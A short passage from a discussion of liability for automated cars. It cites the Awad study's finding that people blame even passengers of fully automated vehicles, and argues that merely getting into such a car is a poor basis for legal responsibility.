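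The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone who chose to use a machine accepted responsibility for whatever it did. Respondents in the earlier version of the Awad study put some blame even on the person inside a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility just by getting in. Getting in is a poor basis for legal liability, because a careful person could well get into an approved driverless taxi but would not use a driving system meant for motorways on a country road against the manufacturer's instructions.
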